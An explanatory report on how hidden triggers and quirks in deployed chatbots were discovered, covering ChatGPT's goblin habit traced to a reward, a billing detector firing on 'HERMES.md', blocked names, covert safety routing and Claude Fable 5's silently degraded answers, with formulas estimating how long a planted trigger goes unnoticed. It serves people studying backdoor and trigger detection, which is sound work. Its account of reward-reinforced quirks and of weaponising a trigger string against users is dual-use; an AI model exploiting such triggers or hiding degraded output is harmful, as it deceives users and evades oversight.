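| During tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Employees saw goblins again | Staff |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI published its explanation | – |

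Users prompted the first investigation, in November, by complaining about the model's tone, not about goblins. One researcher had happened to see a few mentions of goblins and asked for them to be included in the check of ChatGPT's verbal habits. Without that request, OpenAI might have missed this one. Even after measuring the rise, the company did not find it especially alarming.

A rise of 175% means the word "goblin" became 2.75 times as common, but users could easily miss such a rise if the word was rare to begin with. If it had appeared in 1 reply in 10,000 (an invented number), the rate would have gone up to 2.75 in 10,000, and most people would still never have seen the word. By the formula above, detecting that change reliably would take about 96,000 replies from before the launch and as many from after it. No user has that many replies, but a company with ChatGPT's traffic can easily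 search that many once someone has identified the word to look for.

The second investigation found what was setting the behaviour off. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the Nerdy one added a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Dividing each share of the mentions by the matching share of the responses gives the ratio of the two rates:

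(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy reply was therefore about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other reply. If a million replies contained 300 mentions (again an invented number), the 25,000 Nerdy replies would contain 200, or one per 125 replies. The other 975,000 would contain 100, or one per 9,750 replies. Someone using the Nerdy personality might well have seen several goblins over a few weeks and assumed they were part of it.

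The prompt asked for playfulness, though the published part of it doesn't mention goblins. To find where the goblins came from, OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With help from Codex, the researchers compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Comparing answers to the same task was a good control, because some tasks invite more whimsy than others.

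That explained the Nerdy replies but not the goblins that other users saw, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. So the researchers tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A quirk can become much more common in untriggered replies without changing the ratio between the triggered and untriggered rates. In the invented example, if training tripled both rates, Nerdy users would see a goblin in about one reply in 42 and everyone else in about one in 3,250. The ratio would still be 78, so the quirk would look as closely tied to its trigger as before, even though three times as many ordinary replies would contain a goblin.

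OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit in a loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which made such words even more common. When they searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

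The evidence that the reward played a part is fairly strong. The evidence for the spread is more circumstantial, since something else could have raised both rates, and OpenAI says only that its findings suggest this kind of transfer. Training a second model without the reward would have tested this more directly, but the account describes no such experiment. GPT-5.5 offers some support, because it never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

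Because of the delay, GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so removing the reward and filtering the training examples came too late for that model. The company added an instruction to Codex to keep the model from mentioning goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

About five months passed between the first measurement and the public explanation. Users helped early on by saying that something about the tone was off, and again when the goblins had become common enough to be a pattern, but they could not have found the reward. OpenAI had the relevant logs from the start but didn't connect the rise with the Nerdy setting until the second investigation, even though the comparison only required counting one word for each personality. Insecure code would be much harder to find this way, because an operator would have to run a security check on every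 program its model wrote, and DeepSeek has no logs from people who run R1 on their own machines.

### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In spring 2026, users of Claude complained that it kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, a Fortune article dated 14 May, found that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit over several months. According to an article reposted on longform.social, the behaviour began by March and affected models between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

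Late at night, "get some rest" looks like ordinary politeness, and some users found it thoughtful. It was easier to recognise as a quirk when Claude repeated it or got the time wrong. Claude told one user three times in one night to go to sleep. Another user said it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning.

Hundreds of complaints show that the behaviour was real, but they don't establish its rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many conversations took place without such advice. They don't identify a trigger either. One outside expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted suggested that Claude was repeating phrases that people use in similar situations in its training text. Another suggested a hidden instruction in the system prompt, or a tendency to wrap up when a conversation has nearly filled the amount of text the model can handle at once. If that tendency is the cause, the trigger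 is length. Users could test this by asking the same question at the start and end of long conversations and counting the replies that mention sleep, but no such count is known.

Users on Reddit speculated, for example, that Anthropic was looking after their health or that it was trying to save computing power. Fortune described both explanations as unlikely. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models, but he did not say what caused it.

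## Deliberate switches that affected the wrong users

In April 2026 a programmer with a Claude subscription found that Anthropic had charged him about $200 on top of his monthly fee. He had done nothing that should have cost extra. But his notes on changes to his project mentioned a file called "HERMES.md", and Anthropic's billing system treated that name as a sign that he was using another company's software.

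Anthropic had built this switch deliberately and intended it to affect other customers, so the bill resulted from a planted trigger firing by accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built similar switches into their services to enforce a rule or prevent harm. None of the known switches was a backdoor in the usual sense, but they are the closest public evidence of how people discover planted triggers, because the companies eventually confirmed that the switches existed.

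### A file name that changed the bill

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. Subscribers pay a flat fee for a certain amount of use and can turn on "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately as they use it. Some subscribers had connected their accounts to other companies' tools, such as the AI agent OpenClaw. An agent can run day and night and use far more computing than a flat fee covers. *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, reproduces an email in which Anthropic announced that subscriptions would stop covering these "third-party harnesses" on 4 April. Subscribers could then use them only as extra usage.

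To enforce the rule, Anthropic had to work out which program had sent each request. The login couldn't settle this, since the outside tools used the subscriber's own account, so Anthropic looked for signs in the request itself. The programmer's bill went up in four steps:

1. He saved his work with Git, a program that keeps a project's earlier versions. Each saved change is a commit, and it comes with a short message describing the change. At least one of his messages contained "HERMES.md".
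2. Claude Code gathered the state of the project from Git, including commit messages, and put it in the system prompt so that the model would know what he had been working on.
3. Anthropic's detector found "HERMES.md" in the prompt. Hermes is an agent similar to OpenClaw, so the name was presumably on a list of signs of outside tools.
4. The billing system charged the request to extra usage instead of his subscription.

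Anthropic said this was "a bug with the 3rd party harness detection" and with how Claude Code put Git information into the prompt. It did not explain how the detector matched the text. Most commenters assumed that it simply searched for certain strings, which would explain why the trigger had to be exact. Such a search can't distinguish an outside tool's instructions from a note about a file.

The programmer had not typed the trigger into Claude Code, so nobody could have reproduced the charge from his request alone. Claude's answers did not reveal the switch either, because it affected only the billing.

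He isolated the trigger by repeatedly halving his project's history. He removed half of the commits, sent a request and checked whether Anthropic still billed the extra charge. If it did, the trigger was in the half that remained; otherwise, it was in the half he had removed. Finding one commit among n this way takes about log₂ n tests, or about ten for a project with 1,000 commits. Halving the text of the suspect message in the same way leads to the string.

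This is quick only if each test has a clear result. The detector presumably reacted every time the string was present, so one request per test was enough, whereas an intermittent quirk would have required several.

The programmer found the trigger but did not get his money back. Anthropic's support told him that it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that led to wrong billing. Many readers thought a chatbot had written the reply. An engineer then answered his report on GitHub and announced a fix, but apparently ignored the refund request.

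Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund plus credits worth a month's subscription. He explained that support had no way to pass such a complex bug to engineers. He also linked to his original post on X. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 26 April, 22 days after the new rule took effect. The switch may have been active for less time than that, because Anthropic had planned to enforce the rule against OpenClaw first and other tools later.

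Thariq was still emailing the people affected, so the programmer was not the only one. The others may not have noticed the charge, or may have complained without finding the cause. Anthropic did not say how many people were affected, though it could evidently identify them.

### One switch with several symptoms

Around the same time, users found that a string associated with OpenClaw had a similar effect. One of them set up an empty project with a single commit whose message was a short piece of data labelled "openclaw.inbound_meta.v1". When he opened Claude Code and typed "hi", it disconnected immediately, and his account showed that he had used 100% of his session allowance.

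This was a good test because the project contained almost nothing else that could have caused the trouble. But people who repeated it got different results. One got an error for being out of extra usage, but his allowance did not jump to 100%. Another thought nothing had happened until he checked his account and found a $0.20 charge for one prompt. Several saw no effect.

Anthropic may have been changing the detector while people were testing it. The switch's effect also depended on the user's account balance. A user with no extra usage left would get an error and know immediately that something was wrong, while a user with money in the account would get a normal answer and pay a small charge for it without noticing.

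Once the story had spread, people began to see the switch elsewhere. One user was editing a blog post about OpenClaw when Claude suggested that the name was a typo. When he gave it a link to OpenClaw's website, the chat ended because he had reached his usage limit. He admitted this could be a coincidence. Some readers thought Claude was pretending not to know about a competitor, but another pointed out that the model's training data ended in January and so may not have included the name.

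Others saw that maintainers who objected to AI-written code could use the trigger against people by putting the string in their project's files. Claude Code might then stop working, or cost more, for anyone who opened the project. It is unclear whether this would have worked, but an accidental trigger could become a deliberate one once its exact text was public.

### The names ChatGPT could not say

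In late 2024, users had noticed a cruder switch that prevented ChatGPT from writing the name "David Mayer". It would stop mid-sentence when it reached the name and show an error message. People tried hundreds of ways around this, including riddles and codes. They also tried other names and found a few more with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

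OpenAI may have blocked some of these names because ChatGPT had made false claims about those people. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and ChatGPT had also invented an accusation of sexual harassment against Turley. A filter that stops the chatbot from writing a person's name would prevent it from repeating such claims, but it would also affect anyone asking about somebody else with that name, and "David Mayer" is a common name.

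Users could easily isolate the trigger because the error appeared at the same place each time, and they could change the name while keeping the rest of the question. The cause was harder to find, and many people guessed that David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, had asked OpenAI to remove his name, but he denied it. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon afterwards ChatGPT could write it again. The company said little about the other names.

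This switch caused an obvious failure, since the chatbot broke off in the middle of a sentence, but only people who asked for one of a handful of names would see it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company added each name, so the blocks may have been there for a long time before anyone wrote about them.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send "some sensitive conversations" to a model that reasons at length before answering, such as GPT-5-thinking. A conversation with signs of "acute distress", for example, would go to such a model even if the user had picked another one. OpenAI had a pressing reason to make the change, because some of its models had gone along with users' delusions and it faced a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT for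 months (Bellan, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, 2025).

The announcement gave no starting date. On Saturday 27 September, a user on X published evidence that the switching had begun. Each reply from ChatGPT came with technical data that the chat window did not display, including a label for the model that had written it. Some replies were labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", the name of a model that OpenAI had not documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) lists the relevant fields. One recorded that automatic switching was on, and another recorded that the switcher had chosen the model.

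With a label like that, a user can tell from a single reply that another model wrote it, without having to argue about whether the answer seems colder or more cautious than usual. The label doesn't show what triggered the switch, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Lex, who writes under a pseudonym, collected 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and looked at which ones had gone to the safety model. Many were harmless. One was "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus", Nexus being the name the user had given the chatbot. Another asked how Nexus's view differed from that of the underlying language model. The most useful evidence is a pair of requests to shorten an earlier reply:

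| Request | Model that answered |
|---|---|
| "Distil that last reply for me." | GPT-5, as selected |
| "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." | gpt-5-chat-safety |

Lex concludes that the router reacted to any personal or emotional language. The two requests make this plausible, but the second adds both praise and a name, so either or both could have triggered the switch. The requests also came at different points in a conversation, and the router may have taken the earlier messages into account. Sending four versions (plain, with praise, with the name, and with both) several times each in fresh chats would have separated these possibilities. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable", which is fair as a claim that the switch exists, but not as a claim about exactly what triggers it.

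Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement on X, which Willison (2025) reprints. He said ChatGPT might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time, and users who asked ChatGPT which model was active would get an answer.

Lex dates the discovery to 27 September and Turley's confirmation to the next day. The ID numbers of the two posts show that both were made on 27 September, Greenwich time, at about 10:24 and 20:13. Lex may have used Australian time, since the analysis refers to Australian consumer law and it was already the 28th there when Turley posted.

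The lag from the start of the test is less certain. Bellan reports that OpenAI began testing the router "over the weekend". But the first post appeared at 3:24 on Saturday morning in California, so OpenAI had probably started by Friday night at the latest. If Bellan's account is roughly right, a user found the switch within a day or so. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, dates the new safety measures only to "this month", so the lag may have been longer.

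A user who thanks a chatbot warmly is not in acute distress, so the switch was a mistake under the 2 September example. But the same message might count as emotional under Turley's description, so the router may have been working as OpenAI intended. OpenAI did not publish the rules or an error rate.

The Decoder also reports that users identified a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to answer requests that might involve something illegal. It adds that ChatGPT gave no notice when it switched models. Turley said people could ask the chatbot, but this was of limited use because they would first have to suspect a switch.

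Paying customers were especially angry because many had subscribed to use GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred. Nield quotes one who called the model selection menu "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off.

In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT would not comment on his appearance in a photograph. OpenAI support had told him about the "safety routing" test, but he suspected a bug unknown to the company. He may have been right, since a photograph of someone's face is neither emotional nor distressing in itself. When an operator describes a deliberate switch only broadly, users can't tell whether it is working as intended.

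The argument over GPT-4o ended when OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT altogether. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the date as 13 February 2026.

### Claude Fable 5's silent limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of restriction, which several reports conflated.

The first was a visible fallback. If Anthropic's software judged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry to be dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. The same happened if the software suspected distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

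The other restriction applied to work on building the most advanced language models, including systems that prepare training data, software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage on this restriction from Anthropic's system card, the long document on safety and testing that came with the model.

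The passage names three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector changes the model's internal activity as it writes, much as in Golden Gate Claude. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added or adjusted weights, which an operator can apply to particular requests. Anthropic did not say which method it used for what, or how much worse the answers became.

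It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That small share of total traffic could still be a large share of those organisations' requests. Suppose Anthropic had 10,000 customers who each sent 1,000 requests, and all the affected requests came from ten of them. The limits would apply to 3,000 of the 10 million requests, or 300 for each of the ten, which is 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower if these organisations used Claude more than average, but for a laboratory working on language models the effect may not have been rare.

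WinBuzzer's article mixes up the restrictions. It describes the silent limits as a defence against distillation, but the system card lists distillation among the requests with a visible fallback. Someone who relied on the article would think that Anthropic had been secretly altering answers for people it suspected of copying Claude. The silent limits concerned what people were trying to build, whether or not they meant to train anything on Claude's answers.

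People learned about the silent limits by reading a 319-page document in which Anthropic described them. Nobody discovered them by using the model. Willison credits the writer Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the relevant paragraph. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the protests began only hours after the release.

The main objection was to the secrecy. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it may build on it or wrongly conclude that an idea doesn't work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the limits "could silently damage all sorts of work", including some of his own. They would also distort research that measures Claude's capabilities, because the results would reflect Anthropic's restrictions as well as what the model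 could do.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's, which would increase its power over the field. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, joked that Claude would help with research on Alzheimer's disease until it reached the part that involved AI. These are serious arguments about who should have access to the technology, but they would apply equally to a restriction that users were told about.

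Anthropic justified restricting the work by arguing that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic wanted a technical limit that would also slow "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Willison found the reasoning "pretty science-fiction".

That explains why Anthropic wanted a limit, but not why it hid it. The argument for secrecy is that a visible notice helps people evade a detector, because they can learn where the boundary is by rewording a request until the notice disappears. If the answer merely gets worse, they don't know whether to try again. Unfortunately, the same secrecy makes it harder for innocent users to notice when the limit has been applied to them by mistake.

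The day after the release, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limits on frontier AI work visible. It kept the limits, but flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for hacking and biology. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the detector.

It is unclear whether the silent limits ever affected users they were not meant for. Ball worried that they could, and Neyshabur's examples were hypothetical. No user seems to have shown that Fable weakened a particular answer, but this is weak evidence that nobody was wrongly affected, because a silent limit gives users no notice to share as proof.

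### What exposed each switch

The four cases can be compared by the clue that exposed the switch and what is known about the timing.

| Switch | Intended target | What exposed it | What is known about the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's blocked names | Probably false claims about certain people | Replies that stopped with an error | Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it added the blocks |
| "HERMES.md" in Claude Code | Users of outside tools | An unexpected bill | 22 days from the new rule to Thariq's post on X |
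| ChatGPT's safety routing | Users in distress, or in emotional conversations | A model's name in hidden data | Probably about a day from the start of the test to the first post, and ten hours more to confirmation |
| Fable 5's silent limits | Developers of rival models | Anthropic's system card | Hours from release to the first protests |

Users needed no special knowledge to recognise the bill and the error message as signs of a problem, because people check what they have paid and anyone can see that half a sentence is an incomplete answer. But such clues only help if someone who sees them investigates. Most customers who found a strange charge would not have spent hours splitting up their project's history to find the cause, and Anthropic's support did not help the one who did.

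The money mattered a great deal in the HERMES.md case because it gave the programmer a charge to dispute. If Anthropic had kept him on his subscription and counted each of his requests twice against his allowance, he would have seen only that he reached his limit sooner than he expected, which is a common complaint with many possible causes. In the discussion under trq_'s post, one customer describes an allowance that ran out after a few minutes. He repeatedly asked support for an explanation and never got a useful one.

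The clue about ChatGPT's routing was visible only because of how OpenAI happened to build the website. The company could have removed the model's name from the data it sent, or given the safety model an ordinary name. Users would probably still have complained that ChatGPT had become more guarded, but OpenAI could have attributed those complaints to dislike of GPT-5, which many users had found cold when it replaced GPT-4o. As with xAI's change to Grok's instructions, outsiders could see much of the behaviour but needed the company to confirm the reason.

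For Fable's silent limits, the only clue was one that Anthropic chose to publish. Without it, users would have had to find the limits from the answers. Suppose Fable normally solved 80% of a certain kind of programming task and the limits reduced this to 70% (both numbers are invented). By the same formula as for DeepSeek's insecure code, a tester would need

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

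tasks with the limits and another 290 without them. Outsiders had no version of Fable without the limits. They could have compared tasks that Anthropic restricted with similar tasks that it didn't, but a gap of ten points could easily mean that the restricted tasks were harder. With ChatGPT's router, one label on one reply had been enough.

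## How long an accidentally firing trigger would go unnoticed

People noticed Grok's replies about South Africa within hours, but GPT-2's vocabulary was public for about four years before anyone reported its glitch tokens. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long such a wait should be:

reports per day = messages per day × share containing the trigger × chance it fires × chance the user recognises the output as odd × chance the user reports it

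If λ is the number of reports per day, the chance that nobody has reported anything after t days is

chance of silence = exp(−λt)

To see why, suppose each message has a tiny probability p of leading to a report. The probability that none of N messages leads to one is (1 − p)^N. Because p is small, this is almost exactly exp(−Np), and over t days Np equals λt.

The mean wait for the first report is the area under the silence curve, which is 1/λ days. Later reports arrive at the same rate, so the mean wait for k reports is k/λ days. The first report has an even chance of arriving within 0.69/λ days, but one time in twenty it takes more than 3/λ days.

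### Three illustrative examples

The numbers in these examples are invented. In all of them, one message in ten million contains the trigger, the trigger always fires, and 1% of users who recognise the output as odd report it.

| | Large service, obvious output | Large service, subtle output | Small service, obvious output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 million |
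| Users who recognise the output as odd | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Reports per day | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Mean wait for the first report | 2 days | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |
| Mean wait for ten reports | 20 days | 27 years | 55 years |
| Chance of no report in 30 days | 3 in 10 million | 97% | 99% |
| Chance of no report in a year | Practically zero | 69% | 83% |

On the large service, 100 messages a day contain the trigger. If half of the users who send them recognise the output as odd, someone reports it every two days on average, and there is only a 3% chance that no one reports it in the first week.

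The subtle output could be code that is slightly less secure than usual. The trigger fires just as often, but the first report takes nearly three years, by which time the trigger has fired about 100,000 times. On the small service, the trigger fires only once every ten days, and the first report takes about five and a half years but comes after only about 200 firings. The number of firings per report depends on how many users recognise and report the behaviour, whatever the size of the service.

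Testing before release is unlikely to catch a trigger this rare. A developer who tries 1,000 ordinary messages has a one in 10,000 chance of including it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict failures that a small test would miss. They measure each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, which may be small but not zero. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to larger numbers. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

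This method works when risk rises gradually from one query to the next. An exact-string trigger may produce no gradual rise, because the model can behave perfectly on every message that lacks the string. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the most extreme cases.

### How realistic the numbers are

A billion messages a day is a reasonable figure for a very large service. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at more than twice that.

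The best evidence for the 1% reporting rate is *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding chatbot. The developers could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any reply, but did so for only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

That figure covers all replies, including the many that gave nobody a reason to comment. It is more relevant how often people gave a rating when they had an opinion. The researchers used a language model to judge the mood of the developers' next messages, and about 8% (roughly 2,900) sounded pleased or annoyed. Only 32 of those (1.1%) came with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues don't calculate this ratio, but it follows from their counts.

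It is only a rough guide. The automatic judgements of mood matched human ones 75% of the time, and developers at Google may not behave like other users. A thumbs-down also takes only one click, whereas participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people seldom give chatbots feedback, said that explaining why a response is wrong is hard. The rate of useful written reports is therefore probably below 1% for a dull fault. It could be far higher for a bizarre one, since people enjoy sharing strange replies.

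The share of users who recognise an output as odd is harder to estimate, and there is no known measurement of it for language models in ordinary use. It could be close to 1 for a reply about farm murders to a question about a kitten, and close to 0 for a missing security check. If the share is a hundred times smaller, the formula gives a wait a hundred times longer.

The first report may also have no effect. If users of a service with a billion messages a day rated 0.6% of replies, as Google's developers did, the operator would receive six million ratings a day. In the first example, only one rating every two days would be about the trigger. The operator would probably need several similar reports, and someone to connect them, before it looked for a cause, so the wait for ten reports may be more relevant than the wait for one.

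### When a developer cannot reproduce the problem

After the first report, someone still has to isolate the trigger and find the cause. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of how long this can take, even for a company with full access to its own system.

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic attributed this to three bugs in the software that runs the model (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). In spring 2026, users complained again, mostly about Claude Code, and Anthropic attributed the problems to three changes to the product (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

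| What went wrong | Began | Fixed | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code |
| The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models |
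| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning after a long pause | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, and allowances that ran out early |
| A new instruction told Claude to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

Of the six quirks, the deleted reasoning most clearly depended on a particular input. To save computing, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The trigger was the pause, which could be an ordinary lunch break, so someone who copied the same prompt into a fresh session would have seen nothing wrong.

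Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug too. Their own version of the product included an unrelated experiment with message queues, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The bug had already got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also made each request use more of the customer's allowance, so complaints about forgetfulness and complaints about usage limits probably often had the same cause.

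The misrouted requests in 2025 were instead hard to find because at first they made up only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of a set of tests, and misrouting a request lowers its chance of passing by 20 points (both numbers are invented). The average score would then fall by 0.16 points. With 1,000 tests, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the engineers would not have noticed the drop.

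Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing unusual, and users' reports contradicted each other. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the misrouting, which peaked two days later at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

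Logs were of limited help. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback. Even when engineers could read a conversation, they might not be able to reproduce the fault. The token-selection bug depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

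A test can miss a problem simply because it is too narrow, as happened with the instruction to write less. Anthropic tried the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If this meant a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 tasks with the instruction and another 2,900 without it, by the formula used earlier for insecure code. Running the same tasks both ways would reduce the number, but a few hundred could easily miss the drop.

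In both episodes, users complained early and most of the delay came afterwards. Willison (2025) records that Anthropic had acknowledged two of the 2025 bugs by 9 September. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began. In 2026, 50 days passed between the first change and the published explanation on 23 April. Overlapping faults made both investigations harder than a search for a single trigger would be. Still, a fault that users report within two days, as in the first example, could easily take another month to explain.

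Once someone has an input that sets off the behaviour, isolating the trigger can be quick. The halving method that the programmer used to find HERMES.md also works when a trigger fires only 30% of the time, but the tester then needs about 15 normal replies in a row before ruling out a half. Ten rounds take at most 150 requests, which a script could send in an afternoon, with about a 5% chance of a mistake overall. Finding that first input is often harder. In both accounts, Anthropic says that specific examples from users helped it find the faults.

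### The known cases compared

The table gives the dates for the main cases so far and who took each step. "Unknown" means that no date has surfaced.

| Quirk | Onset | First public report | Isolation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 2019, in GPT-2's vocabulary | Early February 2023: enthusiasts and two researchers | January 2023: the two researchers | February 2023: the researchers and their readers |
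| Names ChatGPT could not write | Unknown | Late 2024: users | Late 2024: users | Soon after, for one name only: OpenAI |
| DeepSeek's political censorship | By 20 January 2025 | By 26 January 2025: users | January 2025, for famous subjects: users. Later, for many more: researchers | From early 2025: journalists and researchers |
| Grok ignoring criticism of Musk and Trump | Unknown | By 23 February 2025: users | By 23 February: users | 23 February: an xAI engineer |
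| Grok on South Africa | 14 May 2025, by xAI's account | Same day: users and a journalist | Same day: users and journalists | 15 May: xAI |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August: users | By 4 September: Anthropic | 17 September: Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | By 20 January 2025, if the effect is real | 16 September 2025: the Washington Post, from CrowdStrike's tests | Claimed by CrowdStrike, unconfirmed | Unknown |
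| ChatGPT's safety routing | Probably 26 September 2025 | 27 September: a user | Not established | 27 September, in general terms: OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's goblins | By November 2025 | Date unknown: users | Early 2026: OpenAI | 29 April 2026: OpenAI |
| Claude's advice to sleep | By March 2026 | Date unknown: Reddit users | None known | None known |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Date unknown: users | By 10 April: Anthropic | 23 April: Anthropic |
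| HERMES.md | 4 April 2026 or later | By 26 April: a programmer | By 26 April: the programmer | By 26 April: Anthropic |
| Fable 5's silent limits | 9 June 2026 | 9 June: Anthropic | None by users | 9 June: Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5's reply to a dash | About 24 July 2026 | By 27 July: users | By 27 July: users | Unconfirmed |

Grok's replies about South Africa have the most precise dates. The Decoder credits Aric Toler of the New York Times with first documenting them. Hip-Hop Wired links to his post on X, whose ID number dates it to 17:29 Greenwich time on 14 May, a little over seven hours after the change, or a little over six if xAI meant PST literally. Others may have posted earlier without attracting attention. NBC DFW reports that CNBC then got the same kind of reply using several accounts, which made it unlikely that the trigger was something about Toler's account.

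Fable's limits are the only case in which the operator made the first public report. Operators provided most of the explanations, because most of the causes were in software or training that outsiders couldn't inspect. Outsiders established the causes of glitch tokens and DeepSeek's censorship, where they had public weights to examine.

Sometimes an operator's fix also gives outsiders a clue. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. On 28 April 2026 he commented on the instruction about goblins in Codex's system prompt and guessed that the model would otherwise mention them a lot. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

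### Why the formula and the table can mislead

The formula treats every report as independent, but a public post, unlike a private report, can lead thousands of people to try the trigger. Ten more reports may then arrive within an hour, rather than taking ten times as long as the first.

The formula can also greatly underestimate the delay if the same few people keep entering the trigger. In the first example, the 100 daily messages might all come from five programmers whose software puts the same string into every request. Each programmer is likely to decide only once whether the output is odd and worth reporting. With the same 50% and 1%, the chance that any of the five ever reports it is about 2.5%, but the formula would still predict a report within two days on average.

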